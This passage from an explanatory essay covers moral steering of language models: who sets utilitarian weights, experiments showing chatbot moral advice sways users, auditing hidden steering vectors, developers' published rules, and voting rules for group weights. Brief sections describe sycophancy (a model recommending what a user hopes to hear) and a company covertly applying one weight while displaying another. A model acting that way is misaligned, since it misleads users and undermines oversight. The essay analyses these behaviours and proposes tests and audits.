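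The developer can point out that somebody has to check whether the model handles moral considerations properly before anyone relies on its settings. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. They think competence matters for predicting a model's future behavior. An article from UAB, one author's university, gives deciding how to allocate organ transplants as an example of a task that would need evidence of moral competence.

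*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three difficulties that Haas and colleagues raise. A model may reproduce patterns from its training data without reasoning about the problem. Moral judgments involve many interacting considerations, some of them irrelevant. And a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without having a stable one. Steering makes the last difficulty worse, because a model that follows whatever weight it is given will look principled at every setting. A developer could still test whether the model responds to the relevant considerations at each setting. For example, an answer at αU = 0.9 should take into account that the residents will miss a meal and ignore the colour of the removal van.

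A developer may be well placed to test a model, but that doesn't entitle it to choose everybody's moral theory. Gabriel argues that even if we became confident that one theory was true, we couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree, and could lead to domination. A developer that spread its confidence over several theories would have the same problem, because other people could reasonably hold different credences. *Governing AI through character* makes a related criticism of Anthropic's public texts. It uses the term "moral compression" for reducing many moral languages and disagreements to a portable principle, label or score, which also determines what form later disagreement can take. A framework weight is an extreme case, because it reduces everything a person thinks about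 welfare and duty to one number, on a scale whose designer has already decided what people can disagree about.

The people affected have the most obvious grievance if the answer goes against them, and it would be strange not to consult the friend about her Saturday. But giving her a say in αU is a poor way to include her. Her loss already lowers the utilitarian score of going to the shelter, and her right to the promised help already lowers its deontological score, so a say in the weight would count her twice. She would also want αU set low, while the shelter's residents would want it high. It would be better to ask her about the facts and let her release the user from the promise, which would change the deontological score directly. If an act would violate someone's rights, that person needs a guarantee that others can't outvote.

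The public's claim to set the weights rests on legitimacy. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair despite their different moral beliefs. One way he discusses is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are the leading example, since a utilitarian can support them because they reduce harm, and a religious believer can support them because human life is sacred. But negative rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, settle few questions, and positive rights, such as a right to health care, have less support. Neither kind determines, for example, whether you should help a friend or a shelter.

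Another way is to ask what people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they would want opportunities for human control, and would choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system used in public welfare. This supports letting people set αU for their own decisions while giving everyone the same protections. It probably doesn't yield a number for the decisions they share. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, reasoning from behind the veil supports opposite choices. A car will either hit one pedestrian, with a 90 percent chance of killing him, or swerve into three passers-by, with a 60 percent chance of killing each. A rule inspired by Rawls protects whoever faces the worst risk, so the car swerves. Contissa and colleagues object that someone equally likely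 to be any of the four people should want the car to drive on, because their chance of dying would be 22.5 percent, compared with 45 percent if it swerved.

The public can also be wrong. Gabriel warns against tying AI closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices. And a majority has no obvious right to decide how one person weighs a promise against a good cause. For private advice, it seems best to use the user's own weights, within limits that the public can accept and companies disclose. The public's weights matter more when a public body uses one model to make decisions about everyone.

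### How far moral advice moves its readers

These questions would matter less if people ignored models' moral advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested whether people ignore it. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three of each.

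Each participant then read one of these answers and judged one of two dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, you can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. In the "bridge" dilemma, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger into its path. The researchers attributed the answer either to ChatGPT, which they described as an AI chatbot, or to a moral advisor. Two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer made 24 conditions.

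The advice influenced participants' judgments in both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma, it changed the majority judgment, even when participants knew it came from ChatGPT. Yet 80 percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Participants' reports of what they would have thought without it still differed according to the advice they had read. Only 67 percent thought other participants would have judged the same without it, so people expected others to be more easily influenced than themselves.

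The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source. These attentive participants may also have been the ones the advice influenced most, so the effect on less attentive readers could be smaller. Every participant received advice, so without a comparison group the study can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice or those against it had more influence. The researchers describe the effect as almost the same for both sources, but the difference between sources in the bridge dilemma narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

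*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a group that received no advice. Of these 111 people in Japan, 50.5 percent approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5 percent approved of pushing the stranger. In a second study, 1,814 people each read advice written by GPT-4 on one of four questions, attributed to either ChatGPT or a human expert. The advice changed judgments about diverting the trolley but had no detectable effect on judgments about pushing the stranger, whereas Krügel and colleagues had found that advice reversed the majority view on pushing. Ikeda suggests that judgments based on strong negative feelings resist advice. Other explanations are possible, because Ikeda's experiment also differed from Krügel and colleagues' in country, in the text of the advice and in who was included, and the group without advice came from a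 separate survey.

The advice also changed which surgeon people preferred. Participants who worried about making wrong decisions were more easily influenced, but trust in AI made no difference, which is a problem for developers who hope that sceptical users will protect themselves. The advice may also influence people because it reads well. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a language model's moral evaluations were higher in quality than human ones, and the difference was larger for moral wrongs than for breaches of convention.

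Neither experiment followed its participants afterwards, so the effect may fade within a day. If it lasts, a shared default becomes a bigger concern. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about one billion user messages a day and suggests that any moral leaning it has could affect a whole society's morality. As an invented example, suppose a user at αU = 0.6 talks every week to a model that answers at 0.8, and each conversation closes a tenth of the gap between them. After four weeks she is at 0.669, just past the point where the Saturday advice changes from splitting the day to going to the shelter. A system therefore shouldn't keep inferring a user's weights from her later choices, because it would be measuring its own influence and reporting it as her opinion.

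### Steering the user can't see

A company can choose that influence without telling anyone. If it writes the weights into a hidden prompt, the instruction at least exists as text that an employee or regulator could disclose, or that could leak in a log. A steering vector doesn't appear in the prompt, so two users could send the same message with the same hidden prompt and get answers at αU = 0.2 and αU = 0.9. The company could also show users a weight of 0.5 while applying 0.9.

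Telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't solve this, since the participants in Krügel and colleagues' study knew where the advice came from and followed it anyway. Disclosing the weight is more useful because the user can then ask the same question at another setting and compare the answers. Krügel and colleagues similarly suggest that users ask a chatbot for alternative arguments.

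A single user can't check whether the displayed weight is the real one, because one answer is compatible with many weights. An outside auditor has a better chance by comparing many answers from steered and unsteered versions of the model. If steering raises the share of answers that recommend the shelter from 50 to 60 percent, the auditor needs just under 400 independent answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Collecting that many answers is easy, but usually only the company can provide the unsteered version. The test also compares only verdicts, so it would not detect a vector that changes only the reasons. For models that many people use for advice, it seems reasonable to require companies to record every edit to the hidden states and show the record to auditors.

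Some hidden steering is harmless. For example, few users would want to read about a vector that a developer uses to make answers less rude. But users would probably object if they discovered that somebody had set a weight on utilitarianism for them.

### A model that only agrees

If the model uses the user's own weights, nobody else is pushing her toward a theory, but her views also go unchallenged. Kirk and colleagues list this lack of challenge among the main risks of personalisation. Language models already tend toward sycophancy, repeating the views implied by a user's question. A model fitted to one person could strengthen her confirmation bias, and many such models could make society more polarised.

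A model that follows a user's weights will sometimes give her an answer she doesn't want. Suppose she sets αU at 0.9 and hopes to hear that she should keep her promise to help her friend move. On the scores used throughout, going to the shelter gets 9, splitting the day 6.9, and keeping the promise 1. An honest model therefore recommends the shelter, even though this disappoints her, while a sycophantic one finds a reason to recommend keeping the promise. To check for sycophancy, a tester can ask the question twice at the same weight, once with "I'm really hoping you'll say I should help her move" and once without. The recommendation should stay the same.

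The weights themselves are a harder problem, because a model that takes 0.9 as given doesn't check whether that weight is sensible. It could check while still following the user's setting. After recommending the shelter, it could add that someone with a weight between 0.364 and 0.667 should split the day, and give the best reason for having such a weight. She would then learn how far her 0.9 is from a weight that would change the answer. If her weight were 0.68, she would learn that the answer depends on a difference she probably can't detect in her own opinions.

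### What developers' rules allow

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should treat such requests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI revise theirs often, so the dates matter.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets "operators" (companies that build products on Claude) adjust Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and lets users adjust it within the limits that operators leave. No instruction can override a short list of hard constraints, which includes a ban on helping with weapons capable of mass casualties. The constitution tells Claude to remain uncertain between moral views rather than adopt a fixed framework such as utilitarianism or Kantianism. It also says that answering within a framework is not dishonest if the framework is clear from context. A user who asks for the Saturday case at 70 percent utilitarianism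 therefore seems to be within these rules. It would be harder for a company to justify applying the same weight secretly, because the constitution treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's rules come first, then those of "developers", its word for companies that build on its models, then those of users. Below these are guidelines that context can override. A user could therefore ask for a utilitarian analysis, but even giving utilitarianism a weight of 1 wouldn't permit anything that OpenAI's higher-ranking rules forbid. Under the spec, the model also should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda or change its stance merely to agree with them.

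Both arrangements resemble Kirk and colleagues' three tiers, with the developer and the deploying company above the user. Neither company's document defines a numerical weight on a moral theory, so these are inferences from general rules.

### Three people, one setting

Sometimes several people need one answer. Suppose three friends all promised to help with the move, the shelter has asked them all to come in, and they want to make the same choice, but they set αU at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

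If the friends average their weights, they get 0.533, and the model recommends splitting the day (C). If each person instead votes for the best option at their own weight, A, B and C get one vote each. They tie because each person names only a first choice. At 0.2, the scores are 8 for A, 6.2 for C and 2 for B. At 0.9, they are 9 for B, 6.9 for C and 1 for A, so both friends with strong views rank C second. In pairwise votes, C beats both A and B by two to one, which matches the result of averaging.

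Averaging can give people a reason to misreport their weights. If the third friend reports 1.0 instead of 0.9, the mean rises to 0.567, while the median (the middle value) stays at 0.5. The advice is still C, so she gains nothing by lying. But if the true weights were 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean would be 0.65 and the advice would be C. By reporting 1.0, she would raise the mean to 0.683 and get B, which she prefers. The first friend could respond by reporting 0, which would lower the mean to 0.533 and restore C. Once people expect this, their reports will reflect tactics more than moral views.

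Using the median removes the incentive to misreport. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5, and the third friend can report anything from 0.5 to 1 without changing it. If she reports less than 0.5, the median falls further from the 0.9 she wants. Similarly, the first friend can only raise the median, moving it further from 0.2, and the second already has the result she wants.

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin described all the rules with this property, assuming that each person has one favourite point on a line and likes results less the further they move from it in either direction. He also required that the rule treat everyone alike and never pick a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction. Under these conditions, a rule that uses only people's favourite points makes honesty the best policy if and only if it takes the median of the real reports and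 fixed extra ones, with one fewer extra report than there are people. For three friends, extra reports at 0 and 1 cancel out and give the ordinary median. Two extra reports at 0 give the lowest of the three weights, which might suit a group that wants to break promises only when everybody agrees.

Another advantage of the median is that, if an odd-numbered group uses expected choiceworthiness and accepts the same scores, the option that is best at the median weight can't lose a majority vote to any other. As αU rises, the difference between any two options' totals changes linearly, so people's preference between them can switch at only one weight. Unless the median person is indifferent between the two, everyone on one side of her therefore shares her preference, and together they form a majority. This avoids the circular votes that can arise in the moral parliament. The result holds in every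 dilemma, but it fails if the friends disagree about the scores, for instance about how far half a day's help fulfils a promise.

The median also ignores large minorities. If 51 people choose 0.9 and 49 choose 0.1, the median is 0.9 and the advice is B. The mean is 0.508 and the advice is C, which the 49 would much prefer and the 51 would find tolerable. A group that trusts its members to report honestly may reasonably prefer the mean. With three theories, taking medians can fail. If each of three people gives all their weight to a different theory, each theory receives weights of 1, 0 and 0, so all three medians are zero and the model has no usable weights.

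### Asking the public

The same problems arise on a larger scale for a model that millions of people use. Gabriel notes that individual preferences are often inconsistent, and that Kenneth Arrow and others proved that no general rule for combining rankings satisfies a few mild-looking conditions. That result can be avoided when the options are weights along a single line, but the options in most questions about a model's behaviour can't be arranged that way.

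In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory, the study of such rules, when they train models on feedback from people who disagree. Ordinary training tends to treat disagreement as noise around one correct answer. They proposed collecting a ranking of answers from each person and combining the rankings with a chosen voting rule before training on them. They also proposed modeling each participant, predicting how all of them would vote on a new question, and combining the predicted votes. The friends' rankings on Saturday would make C the winner under a rule based on pairwise majorities, but would produce a tie if only first choices counted. Choosing the rule is therefore also a moral decision, and the developer has to make it openly for the result to have any legitimacy.

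Developers have also tried asking people about the principles directly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that the principles for AI assistants should come from a fair process of social deliberation, and reports efforts to draw them from representative samples or the communities most affected. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's. The two organisations kept the rules that had support across groups with different opinions. Roughly half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules, and the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

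In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to questions that involve values, then compared the rankings with its Model Spec. It reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't.

Both exercises give some support to the idea of widely shared limits, but they provide much less evidence about weights. Keeping only the rules that different groups accept removes the questions they disagree on, which probably include how to balance welfare against duty. People who agree that a chatbot should be honest and impartial can still set αU as far apart as 0.2 and 0.9. To find a public weight, a laboratory would have to put cases like the Saturday dilemma to a representative sample, infer each person's range, and publish the full distribution as well as the median. If most people fell between 0.4 and 0.6, a shared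 default would offend few of them. If they formed two groups near the ends, any single default would be wrong for many people, and the case for letting users choose would be much stronger.
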